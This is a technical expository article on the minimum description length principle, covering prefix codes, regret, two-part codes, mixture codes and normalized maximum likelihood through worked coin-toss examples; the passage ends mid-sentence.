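# The minimum description length principle: two-part codes, one-part codes and their regret

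## Code lengths, model classes and regret

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation of the data that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the explanation and then the data with its help. Statisticians and computer scientists use it mostly for model selection, such as choosing the degree of a polynomial to fit to a set of points, but also for estimation and prediction.

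The rule rests on the observation that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007), the field's main textbook, illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third looks disorderly but contains exactly four times as many 0s as 1s. Fewer than 2^7213 sequences have that property, so the third can be described by stating the property and then giving the sequence's position in a list of all such sequences, which is a number of at most 7,213 binary digits. Although this regularity is only statistical, it shortens the description by more than a quarter.

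### Why the best fit is not enough

A simpler rule would be to pick whatever explanation fits the data best. To see what goes wrong, it helps to keep two things apart. A hypothesis is one probability distribution over data, such as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. A model class is a set of hypotheses, such as all coins with some fixed bias. (Much of the literature uses "model" for one or the other, depending on the author.)

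Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 70 heads. A coin that lands heads with probability θ gives that sequence the probability θ^70 × (1 − θ)^30, whatever the order of the heads and tails. This probability is highest at θ = 0.7, the observed frequency of heads. Picking the hypothesis that makes the data most probable is called maximum likelihood, and it gives a reasonable answer within this small class of hypotheses.

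A richer class allows each toss to have its own bias. One hypothesis in it has bias 1 at each of the 70 tosses that came up heads and bias 0 at the other 30. It gives the observed sequence probability 1, so maximum likelihood selects it over every coin with a fixed bias, but it is useless because it contains no information about toss 101. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the richer class still contains the true hypothesis. Maximum likelihood does not select it because the class contains so many others that one of them matches the chance outcomes better.

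This is overfitting, and it also happens with curves. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any n points, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, but it typically fits new points from the same source poorly. Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain more generally in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that adding hypotheses to a class can only raise its best fit. If classes are nested, choosing the one with the best fit therefore selects the largest, except on very special data.

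### Where the principle came from

The idea of judging explanations by their length dates from the 1960s. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) gave each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, output it. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data and halts, comes from this work. It is named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached it independently in 1965. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes it as a side product of Solomonoff's theory of induction.

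Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, arrived at a practical version of the idea without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. They wanted to sort things, such as animal specimens, into classes by their measurements. They proposed writing a message that first describes the classes and then gives each thing's class and its measurements, in a code suited to that class. The best classification is the one with the shortest total message. They noted that maximum likelihood could not settle the number of classes, because the second part of the message only gets shorter as the number grows. Their approach became the minimum message length principle. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, applied a similar idea to time series and gave MDL its name. In that paper, the shortest description determines both the whole-number parameters that set a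 hypothesis's structure and the real-valued parameters. Rissanen knew of Wallace's work but drew more on Kolmogorov and on the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The two schools still differ in outlook. Roos's encyclopedia entry, *Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes minimum message length as a Bayesian approach and MDL as a non-Bayesian one.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every data sequence, or even compute its length. The length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a compiler from one to the other, which hardly matters for very long data but dominates for 100 coin tosses. Practical MDL therefore starts from a chosen model class, narrow enough to make code lengths computable and broad enough to capture the expected regularities. Grünwald acknowledges that some regular sequences will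 then look random. For example, a short program generates the binary digits of π, but a model class of biased coins cannot compress them.

### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible data sequence a string of binary digits, its codeword. MDL works with prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where each codeword ends without commas between them. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the letters a, b and c form a prefix code. The codewords 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01, and the string 010 could mean either ab or ca.

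Short codewords are a limited resource. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all possible x.

To see why, suppose fair coin tosses generate a string of binary digits. The string begins with a given codeword of length L with probability 2^(−L). No codeword is the beginning of another, so the string can begin with at most one of them, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

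The numbers 2^(−L(x)) thus behave like probabilities. Every prefix code defines a distribution (if the sum falls short of 1, one can assign the remainder to an outcome that never occurs). In the other direction, Claude Shannon showed how to turn any distribution P into a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole numbers. One lists the sequences from most to least probable and takes, for each, the first few binary digits of the total probability of those before it. When the codeword covers the whole data sequence, rounding costs less than one bit, and MDL ignores it. Nobody needs to write out the codewords either. Only the lengths matter:

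code length of x = −log₂ P(x).

Halving a sequence's probability lengthens its code by one bit, so the maximum likelihood hypothesis is the one that gives the data the shortest code length. Grünwald stresses that one can use a code without believing that its distribution produced the data.

A fair coin gives every sequence of 100 tosses probability 2^(−100), so its code uses 100 bits. If the probability of heads is 0.7, each head takes −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.515 bits and each tail takes −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.737 bits. The 70 heads and 30 tails then take about 88.1 bits, 11.9 fewer than with the fair-coin code.

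A saving of 11.9 bits is large, provided the code was chosen before the data were seen. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998), a technical survey, states that the probability of a code beating the code of the true source by c bits or more is at most 2^(−c). If the coin were fair, someone who chose the 0.7 code before the first toss would therefore have had a probability of at most about 1 in 3,700 of saving 11.9 bits. The bound does not apply to someone who chooses 0.7 afterwards, because once the data are known, one can always construct a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword "1".

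### A class does not define a code

A class of hypotheses provides many codes, one for each hypothesis. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree beforehand only that some coin with a fixed bias will suit the data. The sender sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, uses the code for a bias of 0.7 and transmits about 88 bits. The receiver cannot decode them, because the choice of code depends on the number of heads, which the receiver does not yet know.

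No other prefix code can achieve the same lengths either, as two tosses are enough to show. For two heads, the best bias in hindsight is 1 and the code length is 0 bits. For two tails, the best bias is 0 and the length is also 0 bits. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best bias is 0.5 and the length is 2 bits. The Kraft sum is 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, which is above the limit of 1, so no prefix code has these lengths. Grünwald proves the general result for any class with at least two different hypotheses. The 88.1 bits are therefore a benchmark computed after seeing the sequence, and no code fixed in advance can match this benchmark on every sequence.

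MDL avoids this problem by representing each class with a single distribution, chosen before the data arrive. Grünwald and Roos explain that this also protects it against overfitting, because the probabilities must total 1, so a better fit to some sequences means a worse fit to others. The class in which every toss has its own bias contains a perfect hypothesis for each of the 2^100 possible sequences. But a single distribution that treats them all alike can give each a probability of only 2^(−100). The code length is then 100 bits, so the class doesn't compress the data at all.

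### Regret and universal codes

How good a representative is a given code? The usual measure is regret, the code length actually spent on the data minus the code length under the hypothesis in the class that fits those data best in hindsight:

regret on x = L(x) − min over hypotheses P in the class of (−log₂ P(x)).

The fair-coin code has a regret of 100 − 88.1 = 11.9 bits on the 70-heads data, relative to the class of all fixed biases. On a sequence with 50 heads, its regret would be zero. Because the sequence isn't known in advance, a natural way to judge a code is by its worst-case regret, the largest regret over all sequences of the given length. The worst-case regrets for codes based on a single coin are as follows.

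| Bias of the coin | Bits spent on the 70-heads data | Regret on those data | Worst-case regret over all sequences of 100 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 11.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.6 | 91.2 | 3.1 | 132.2 |
| 0.7 | 88.1 | 0 | 173.7 |
| 0.8 | 92.2 | 4.1 | 232.2 |
| 0.9 | 110.3 | 22.2 | 332.2 |

For sequences of 100 tosses, the fair coin's regret relative to the class of biased coins is largest when the tosses are all tails or all heads. The fair coin uses 100 bits to encode either sequence, while the best coin in hindsight uses 0, so the regret is one bit per toss. This rate is the same for any number of tosses, and every other single coin has a larger worst-case regret.

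A code is universal for a class if its regret grows more slowly than the amount of data, so that the regret per toss shrinks towards zero. No single coin is universal for the class of coins, so a universal code must use a distribution from outside the class. Some universal codes specify a hypothesis and then encode the data with it, some average over all the hypotheses, and one, normalized maximum likelihood, has the smallest possible worst-case regret. For coins, good versions of all three have regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses.

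A universal code is universal only relative to the chosen class, so a small regret does not mean that the class suits the data. If heads and tails alternate perfectly for 100 tosses, the fair-coin code has zero regret but still uses 100 bits to encode a sequence that a few words could describe. A code from outside the class that exploits the alternation would have negative regret.

### Redundancy, and the true source

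Information theorists often use a different measure, redundancy, which assumes that the data come from some source with distribution S. The code with lengths −log₂ S(x) then has the smallest expected length of all codes, and the redundancy of another code is its expected extra length compared with that one. If the other code has distribution Q, its redundancy is the average of log₂ S(x) − log₂ Q(x) over data drawn from S. This quantity, called the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when Q equals S.

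Over 100 tosses, the redundancy of the fair-coin code is 0 bits if the coin is fair, 2.9 bits if its true bias is 0.6 and 11.9 bits if it is 0.7. Observing 70 heads makes a fair coin unlikely but does not determine the true bias, and if the tosses influence one another, no fixed bias is correct. The regret is 11.9 bits in every case, because it is calculated from only the observed sequence and the class. Worst-case regret also requires no assumption about the true source, because it is a maximum over sequences, whereas the worst-case redundancy of a class is a maximum over possible sources and assumes that one of them is the true source.

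Barron and colleagues compare the two benchmarks and observe that neither is attainable, since nobody knows the source and the hindsight lengths violate the Kraft inequality. They build on the hindsight lengths, largely because these can be computed from the data alone. When the source belongs to the class, the hindsight lengths are also the stricter benchmark, because the best hypothesis in hindsight never needs more bits than the source's own code. A code's expected regret is therefore at least as large as its redundancy.

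This independence from a true source was central for Rissanen, who held that nobody can verify the assumption that data are a sample from some distribution, and that a method should make sense without it. Roos concedes that researchers still often assume a true source, for the sake of argument, to show that better compression means better modelling. Grünwald regards such results as a sanity check on MDL, which does not itself rest on the assumption. If a method cannot find a source in the model class even with plenty of data, there is little reason to trust it when the source is outside the class.

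## Write a code that names a hypothesis first

No code based on a single coin is universal for the class of biased coins, and if the sender picks the best coin after seeing the tosses, the receiver cannot decode them without knowing which coin was picked. The simplest remedy is for the sender to name the coin. The message then has two parts, the first naming a hypothesis and the second encoding the data with that hypothesis's code. Rissanen's 1978 paper used a two-part code, which Grünwald and Roos describe as the oldest universal distribution in MDL. The minimum message length school calls the first part the "assertion" and the second the "detail", terms that *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) also uses.

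### The procedure

1. Before seeing the data, list the hypotheses. The list may be infinite, but it must be possible to number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, because there are only that many finite codewords.
2. Give each hypothesis H a code length L(H), so that the numbers 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most 1. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix code with these lengths then exists.
3. For each hypothesis, add the code length of the data x under it, −log₂ P_H(x).
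4. Choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum.

The two-part code length of the data is therefore

L(x) = min over listed H of [L(H) − log₂ P_H(x)].

For curves, a hypothesis might be a polynomial, with its coefficients written to a few digits, plus normally distributed noise around the curve. A higher-degree polynomial has more coefficients to write down, while one that fits badly leaves larger errors to encode in the second part. Measurements such as heights are real numbers, so the sender also has to round the data. Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, point out that rounding adds the same number of bits under every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the choice.

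The user has real freedom only in step 2. Grünwald argues that step 3 allows just one reasonable code, because any other code lengths for the data under H would be the right lengths for a different distribution. If the data came from that distribution, the method could keep choosing H no matter how much data arrived.

### The price of the first part

The minimum in the formula cannot exceed any of the sums it ranges over. For every hypothesis H on the list and every data sequence x,

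L(x) − (−log₂ P_H(x)) ≤ L(H).

The two-part code is thus at most L(H) bits longer than the code based on H alone, whatever the data. If each of M hypotheses gets the same code length, log₂ M, the two-part code always uses the best-fitting one, and its regret relative to the list is exactly log₂ M bits on every sequence.

Grünwald illustrates this with nine coins, whose biases are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Naming one of them takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Encoding the 70 heads in 100 tosses with the coin of bias 0.7 takes another 88.1 bits, for a total of 91.3. The first part stays at 3.2 bits for longer sequences, but the second grows by at least 0.15 bits with every toss, even when all the tosses are heads and the sender names the coin with bias 0.9.

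An infinite list needs unequal lengths, because equal ones would violate the Kraft inequality. One solution is to number the hypotheses and encode the number. A simple code for a whole number j starts with about log₂ j zeros, to announce how many digits will follow, then has a 1, and then gives j itself in binary. This takes about 2 log₂ j + 1 bits, or 21 bits for the thousandth hypothesis. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, introduced a more economical code with length

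log₂ j + log₂ log₂ j + log₂ log₂ log₂ j + … + 1.5,

where the sum includes only the positive terms. The thousandth hypothesis then costs 17.3 bits. Under either code, no single number bounds the regret relative to the whole list. The code catches up with the best of the first j hypotheses once there are enough data to make the cost of naming number j unimportant, and a larger j requires more data.

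Regret can be much larger relative to hypotheses that are not on the list. If all 100 tosses are heads, the nine-coin code needs 15.2 + 3.2 = 18.4 bits, while a code based on a coin with bias 1 needs none. Each further head adds 0.15 bits to this excess, so the nine-coin code, though universal for its nine coins, is not universal for all biased coins.

### How precisely to state a parameter

There are uncountably many biases between 0 and 1, so no code can give each one a finite codeword. A two-part code for this class has to use a grid of selected biases. A finer grid has more points, so naming one takes more bits. With a coarser grid, the nearest available bias may be further from the best one, and the data then take more bits to encode. The best spacing minimizes the total number of bits for the bias and the data.

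Let θ̂ be the bias that fits the n tosses best. Since the data's code length has its minimum there, its slope at θ̂ is zero, and for nearby biases the extra length grows with the square of the distance:

extra bits at θ ≈ n J (θ − θ̂)² / (2 ln 2).

J measures how sharply the fit worsens per toss, and statisticians call it the Fisher information. For a coin it is 1/(θ̂(1 − θ̂)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 4.8 at 0.7. On a grid with spacing d, the nearest point is at most d/2 away. There are about 1/d points, so the largest total regret is approximately

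log₂(1/d) + n J d² / (8 ln 2).

Halving the spacing always adds one bit to the first term and divides the second by four. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = 2/√(nJ).

For a coin that is close to fair, this is a spacing of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 tosses. The misfit is then at most 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.7 bits, however large n is. The table below shows the trade-off for 100 tosses when the observed frequency is near 0.5 and halfway between two grid points.

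| Number of biases | Spacing | Bits to name one | Extra bits for misfit | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 5.3 | 0.05 | 5.4 |

The spacing also has an intuitive explanation. Hansen and Yu explain that the error in estimating a parameter from n observations is typically on the order of 1/√n, so further digits would mostly describe chance. When a fair coin is tossed 100 times, the frequency of heads typically differs from 0.50 by about 0.05, so it is hard to tell a bias of 0.50 from one of 0.51 with that many tosses.

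With k parameters, the grid has about √n steps in each of k directions. As Roos (2009), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, calculates, that makes about n^(k/2) points, and naming one of them costs

log₂ n^(k/2) = (k/2) log₂ n bits.

The misfit adds a constant that depends on k but not on n. Rissanen obtained this total with his 1978 code, which rounds each of the k best-fitting parameters to an accuracy of order 1/√n, then encodes the rounded values followed by the data. Each parameter takes another half bit whenever the amount of data doubles. According to Roos, Rissanen later proved that (k/2) log₂ n is a lower limit for universal codes, except for a negligible set of sources in the class. A better code can therefore reduce the constant but, for almost all sources, not the logarithmic term.

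The derivation assumes a smooth class with a well-defined best fit. Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, surveys several model selection methods based on the same quadratic expansion and warns that users often take the final formula without checking its conditions. These conditions fail, for example, at the edges of the class of coins.

### Two codes for 70 heads

The most straightforward two-part code for 100 tosses first specifies the exact frequency of heads. There are 101 possible frequencies, from 0/100 to 100/100, so this part takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. The second part encodes the tosses using the best coin in hindsight, which takes 88.1 bits, for a total of 94.8 bits.

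The other code uses only the ten biases 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, so naming one takes 3.3 bits. The list doesn't include 0.7, and the best substitute is 0.65, which takes 0.8 more bits to encode these data. The total is about 92.3 bits, 2.5 fewer than with the first code. Both codes take fewer bits than the 100 of the fair-coin code, even including the bits that name the coin.

The coarser grid's advantage grows with the amount of data. For 10,000 tosses, specifying the exact frequency takes 13.3 bits, whereas specifying one of 100 evenly spaced biases takes 6.6.

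However, the evenly spaced grid works badly near biases of 0 and 1. If all 100 tosses are heads, the nearest bias on the grid is 0.95, the misfit is 7.4 bits, and the regret is 10.7 bits, compared with 6.7 for the code that names the exact frequency. With a spacing of 1/√n, the misfit when all tosses are heads grows like √n, so the code is still universal but its worst-case regret is not logarithmic. Grünwald and Roos therefore state the (k/2) log n result for data whose best-fitting parameters stay away from the boundary, and require a clever choice of grid.

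For coins, the formula for d gives a better grid, since J becomes very large near 0 and 1. The spacing should be proportional to √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), the standard error of the estimated bias. Hansen and Yu also recommend accounting for the full estimation error, not only its 1/√n rate. Ten biases spaced this way are 0.006, 0.054, 0.146, 0.273, 0.422 and their mirror images above 0.5.

| Biases on the list | First part | Second part, 70 heads | Total, 70 heads | Regret, 70 heads | Regret, 100 heads |
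| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 101 possible frequencies | 6.66 | 88.13 | 94.79 | 6.66 | 6.66 |
| Ten, evenly spaced | 3.32 | 88.94 | 92.26 | 4.13 | 10.72 |
| Ten, spaced by standard error | 3.32 | 88.39 | 91.71 | 3.58 | 4.21 |

The regret of the last code is at most 5.1 bits on any sequence of 100 tosses. A grid's total on a single data set is not enough to judge it by. A list with only the biases 0.25 and 0.75 would encode the sequence with 70 heads in 90.1 bits, fewer than any code in the table, because 0.75 happens to be close to 0.7, but its regret on a sequence with 50 heads would be 21.8 bits.

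### When a hypothesis doesn't pay for itself

Hansen and Yu apply a two-part code to 6,429 trading days of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index. One sequence records whether each day's return was higher than the day before, and a second records whether its volatility was. Without a hypothesis, each sequence takes 6,429 bits. They first encode the exact number of increases, which takes 13 bits, and then encode the sequence as flips of a coin with that proportion of heads.

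Volatility rose on 31% of the days, and its sequence takes 5,789 bits in total, a saving of 10%. For returns the share was 49.5%. The best coin saves only one bit there, so with the 13 bits for naming it the total is 6,441, longer than the plain list. A coarser grid would reduce the 13 bits to about 6 or 7, still more than the one bit gained. By maximum likelihood, a bias of 0.495 is better than a fair coin, but in a two-part code it saves fewer bits than it takes to state.

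The return sequence still has some regularity. Hansen and Yu find that an up tends to follow a down and vice versa, and they use this pattern to compress the sequence to 6,181 bits with a different kind of code. The class of biased coins cannot express this pattern because each toss is independent of the last.

### The choice of language

The Kraft inequality limits the lengths L(H) but does not determine them, so two people who use different codes for the hypotheses may choose different hypotheses. Suppose the list consists of the fair coin and the ten evenly spaced biases. One user regards the fair coin as special and gives it a codeword of 1 bit, leaving 4.3 bits for each of the others. Another user gives all eleven hypotheses 3.5 bits each. The best biased coin has bias 0.65, both for 7 heads in 10 tosses and for 70 in 100.

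| Code for the hypotheses | Data | Total with the fair coin | Total with bias 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short codeword for the fair coin | 7 heads in 10 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| Equal lengths | 7 heads in 10 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Short codeword for the fair coin | 70 heads in 100 | 101.0 | 93.3 |
| Equal lengths | 70 heads in 100 | 103.5 | 92.4 |

The two users disagree after 10 tosses but agree after 100. Giving the fair coin a short codeword, instead of giving both coins codewords of equal length, shifts the comparison by 3.3 bits regardless of the number of tosses. But the biased coin's advantage in fitting the data grows with the number of tosses, from 1.1 bits after 10 to 11.1 bits after 100.

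According to Grünwald, for many classes, if the data come from a source on the list, the two-part method selects that source in all sufficiently large samples, whatever fixed code is used for the hypotheses. The sample size required depends on the source and the code, and practical samples may be far too small. Grünwald therefore does not think the result justifies using arbitrary codes.

The condition that the code is fixed also matters. Grünwald gives an example with Markov chains, in which the probability of each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding outcomes. For a sequence of length n, one could list only chains that use the previous n − 1 outcomes and predict every outcome with certainty, and give them all the same code length. The first part would then not affect the choice, so the method would reduce to maximum likelihood and overfit at every sample size. The 1/√n grid also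 changes with n, but it avoids this problem because each additional parameter still makes the first part longer.

A Bayesian can read 2^(−L(H)) as the prior probability of H and choose the code lengths L(H) to match prior beliefs. Wallace's school accepts this reading and minimizes the expected length of the message. Rissanen, as Lanterman describes, treated such priors as technical tools and sought codes that do well in the worst case, whatever the source of the data. In his early papers, he chose the code for the hypotheses by applying the MDL principle to that code as well, making the total description length as short as possible for the least favourable data. This removes much of the arbitrariness, but Grünwald notes that it requires a cumbersome discretization of the hypothesis class, which is not always feasible.

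A more ambitious reply is to define L(H) as the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer calculate the probabilities H assigns to data. Li and Vitanyi (1997) present practical two-part MDL as a computable approximation to an ideal, uncomputable method of this kind. Every general-purpose programming language gives a hypothesis the same length up to a constant, so the user can no longer make a hypothesis simple merely by giving it a short codeword.

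The constant, however, weakens this reply. Even a 125-character compiler takes 1,000 bits, while the biased coin leads by 11.1 bits after 100 tosses. In small samples the choice may therefore depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax, as Grünwald objects. The universal-machine version guarantees that the language's influence stays bounded as data accumulate. A fixed code for a fixed list of coins guarantees this too, but the universal-machine bound covers every computable hypothesis at once.

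### The wasted bits

Even with an agreed language, a two-part code is longer than necessary because it has several codewords for the same data. The sender could name any coin on the list that gives the sequence a positive probability and encode the tosses with it. The sender always uses the shortest of these messages, but the others still use up part of the total that the Kraft inequality allows.

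Two coin tosses are enough to show this. The possible frequencies of heads are 0, ½ and 1, and naming one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The sender can encode two heads in 1.6 bits by naming the coin with bias 1, or in 3.6 bits by naming the fair coin and adding 2 bits for the tosses. The longer message is never useful, and the same is true for two tails. The shortest messages for the four sequences correspond to the probabilities ⅓, ⅓, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to ⅚. The remaining ⅙ belongs to the unused messages for two heads and two tails.

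For 100 tosses, the probabilities under the code that names the exact frequency add up to only 0.13, so every codeword could be 2.9 bits shorter without violating the Kraft inequality. A receiver who has read the bias 0.7 knows that the sequence contains exactly 70 heads, but the second part still reserves codewords for sequences with other numbers of heads. A coin with bias 0.7 produces exactly 70 heads only 9% of the time, so most of the second part's probability goes to sequences that never follow this first part.

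Within one list, the waste doesn't affect which hypothesis is chosen, because removing it would shorten every total by the same amount. It can matter when comparing model classes, because one class may waste more bits than another and look worse for that reason alone. Grünwald and Roos give this problem and the difficulty of constructing a grid as the two motives for moving to one-part codes, which remove the waste by giving each sequence a single codeword.

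## Write a code that uses the whole class at once

A one-part code avoids the waste of two-part codes by giving each sequence a single codeword, whose length comes from one distribution built from the whole class. There are two main ways to build this distribution. The mixture code takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to the sequence. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) takes the largest of these probabilities and scales it down so that the total over all sequences is 1.

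### Averaging the hypotheses

Take a list of hypotheses with code lengths L(H), as for a two-part code, and give each one the weight w(H) = 2^(−L(H)). The mixture distribution is

P_mix(x) = Σ w(H) P_H(x), summing over the listed H.

Each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1 over all sequences, so the mixture's add up to the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P_mix(x) exists. It is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights, because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as its largest term:

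−log₂ Σ w(H) P_H(x) ≤ −log₂ max w(H) P_H(x) = min [L(H) − log₂ P_H(x)].

The right-hand side is the two-part code length. Grünwald adds that the mixture code is strictly shorter when more than one hypothesis gives the data a positive probability.

The size of the saving depends on how many hypotheses fit nearly as well as the best one. Among the ten equally weighted biases spaced by standard error, 0.727 fits the sequence with 70 heads much better than the other nine, so the mixture reduces the total only from 91.71 to 91.64 bits. On a sequence with 50 heads, the biases 0.422 and 0.578 fit equally well. The two-part code uses only one of them, while the mixture adds their probabilities and saves a full bit.

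For a continuous class, such as all biased coins, the weights become a density w(θ) and the sum becomes an integral, so we don't have to design a grid. Bayesian statisticians call w the prior and P_mix(x) the marginal likelihood. Under a mixture of coins, the probability of heads on the next toss depends on the earlier tosses, so the mixture is not itself a coin. These conditional probabilities also make it possible to build the code toss by toss.

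Barron and colleagues show that no code has a smaller expected regret than the mixture if one draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and then draws data from it. This is a strong reason to use the mixture for someone who believes the weights. Someone without such beliefs still has to choose weights, and the choice affects the code length.

### Normalizing the best fit

NML does without weights. Let θ̂(x) be the parameter value that fits x best. The probabilities P_θ̂(x)(x) correspond to the hindsight code lengths, which no prefix code can achieve because they add up to more than 1. NML divides them by their sum:

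P_NML(x) = P_θ̂(x)(x) / C, where C = Σ P_θ̂(y)(y), summing over all sequences y of the same length.

For two coin tosses, C is 2.5, the Kraft sum that rules out the hindsight lengths. The NML probabilities are 0.4 each for two heads and two tails, and 0.1 for each mixed sequence. Two heads take 1.32 bits instead of 0, and a head followed by a tail takes 3.32 bits instead of 2, so the regret is 1.32 bits in both cases.

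For any class with a finite C, the code length is −log₂ P_θ̂(x)(x) + log₂ C. The first term is the hindsight length, so the regret is log₂ C on every sequence.

The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other code has such a small worst-case regret. Let Q be the distribution of some other code. The NML probabilities add up to exactly 1 and those of Q to at most 1, so if Q differs from P_NML, some sequence z must have Q(z) < P_NML(z). The code based on Q is longer on z than the NML code, so its regret on z, and therefore its worst-case regret, is more than log₂ C.

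The literature calls log₂ C the parametric complexity of the class, and the NML code length the stochastic complexity of the data. Grünwald explains the first name by counting hypotheses. For a list of M hypotheses,

C = M − Σ (probability, if hypothesis j is the source, that another one fits best), summing over j.

So C is the effective number of hypotheses that the data can distinguish. For the nine coins with biases 0.1 to 0.9 and 100 tosses, C is about 7, so the NML regret is 2.8 bits, compared with 3.2 for the two-part code. With more tosses the coins become easier to tell apart, C approaches 9, and the two-part code's disadvantage disappears. If the class instead allows each of the 100 tosses its own bias, C is 2^100 and the regret is 100 bits.

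For the class of all biased coins, one can group the sequences by their number of heads k:

C = Σ (n choose k) (k/n)^k ((n − k)/n)^(n − k), for k from 0 to n.

Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. Roos lists the sum as 2 for one toss, 2.5 for two and 13.21 for 100. The regret on any sequence of 100 tosses is therefore log₂ 13.21 ≈ 3.72 bits, and the sequence with 70 heads takes 88.13 + 3.72 = 91.85 bits.

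One drawback is that the sender and receiver must fix the number of tosses in advance. The NML code for two tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.400, but the NML code for three tosses gives the sequences that begin with two heads a total probability of 0.397. A mixture with fixed weights gives the same probability in both cases.

### How the regret grows

Computing C exactly can be hard, but there is a widely used approximation for large samples. To derive it for one parameter, group the data by their best-fitting value, as with the coins. C is then a sum over the possible values t of the probability that the hypothesis t produces data for which t is the best fit. In a large sample from t, the best-fitting value roughly follows a normal distribution around t with variance 1/(nJ(t)), where J is the Fisher information. The height of that bell curve at its centre is √(nJ(t)/2π), and adding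 up the heights gives

C ≈ √(n/2π) ∫ √J(θ) dθ.

With k parameters there are k factors of √(n/2π). Taking logarithms gives

log₂ C = (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|J(θ)| dθ + o(1),

where o(1) is a remainder that shrinks to zero as n grows. Rissanen published this expansion in 1996.

The first term grows by half a bit per parameter each time the amount of data doubles. The second doesn't depend on n and measures how many distinguishable hypotheses the class contains. Fisher information, J(θ), is the second derivative of −ln P_θ(x) with respect to θ, averaged over data from θ and divided by n. Where it is large, the data can distinguish nearby hypotheses, so a good two-part grid is finer there. With several parameters, J is a matrix of second derivatives for all pairs of parameters, and |J| is its determinant. Most authors write Fisher information as I(θ).

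For a coin, J(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is π. The formula then simplifies to ½ log₂(πn/2), which is 3.65 bits for 100 tosses, close to the exact 3.72. (Grünwald's tutorial prints a constant that is 3 bits lower, because it uses θ(1 − θ), the reciprocal of the Fisher information.)

Two classes with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in the second term. Coins with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6 also form a one-parameter class, but their integral is only 0.40. In large samples, its regret is about 3 bits smaller than that of the class of all coins.

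The expansion holds for exponential families, such as coins, normal distributions and Poisson distributions, if C and the integral are finite and the best-fitting parameters stay away from the boundary. It also holds for some other classes that behave similarly in large samples. Grünwald cites work by Dean Foster and Robert Stine showing that it is in general valid only if k is much smaller than n.

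Wallace and Dowe, in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding*, analyse a class where it fails. The data are n measurements spread uniformly over an interval of width 1, whose centre is unknown but lies within a known range of length R. As the assumed centre moves, the probability of the data stays constant until a measurement falls outside the interval, then drops to zero, so the Fisher information does not exist. A direct count gives C ≈ Rn, so this single parameter adds a whole bit to the regret each time the amount of data doubles.

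Wallace and Dowe also use the example to criticize NML. Every data set that fits into an interval of width 1 has the same maximum probability, so NML gives them all the same code length. A mixture with uniform weights uses fewer bits when the measurements span a smaller range, because more centres are then compatible with them. For 100 measurements, the mixture code is 3.3 bits shorter than the NML code if they span 0.9 of the possible width and 3.3 bits longer if they span 0.999. If the class contains the source, the mixture code is about 0.6 bits shorter on average. NML still has the smallest worst-case regret, as Shtarkov proved, but in this class its code length depends only on how well the best hypothesis fits the data, not on how many hypotheses fit.

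### Weights that match NML

In smooth classes, a mixture can come very close to NML if its weights are right. Near the best fit, the probability of the data as a function of θ is roughly a bell curve:

P_θ(x) ≈ P_θ̂(x) exp(−nJ(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)²/2).

In a large sample the curve is so narrow that the weight density hardly changes across it, so the mixture is approximately the area under the curve times w(θ̂). The area is P_θ̂(x) √(2π/(nJ(θ̂))), and the regret of the mixture is therefore

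½ log₂(n/2π) + log₂ √J(θ̂) − log₂ w(θ̂) + o(1).

With uniform weights, the regret is larger where J is larger. To make it the same everywhere, w must be proportional to √J. Since a density has to integrate to 1, this leaves only

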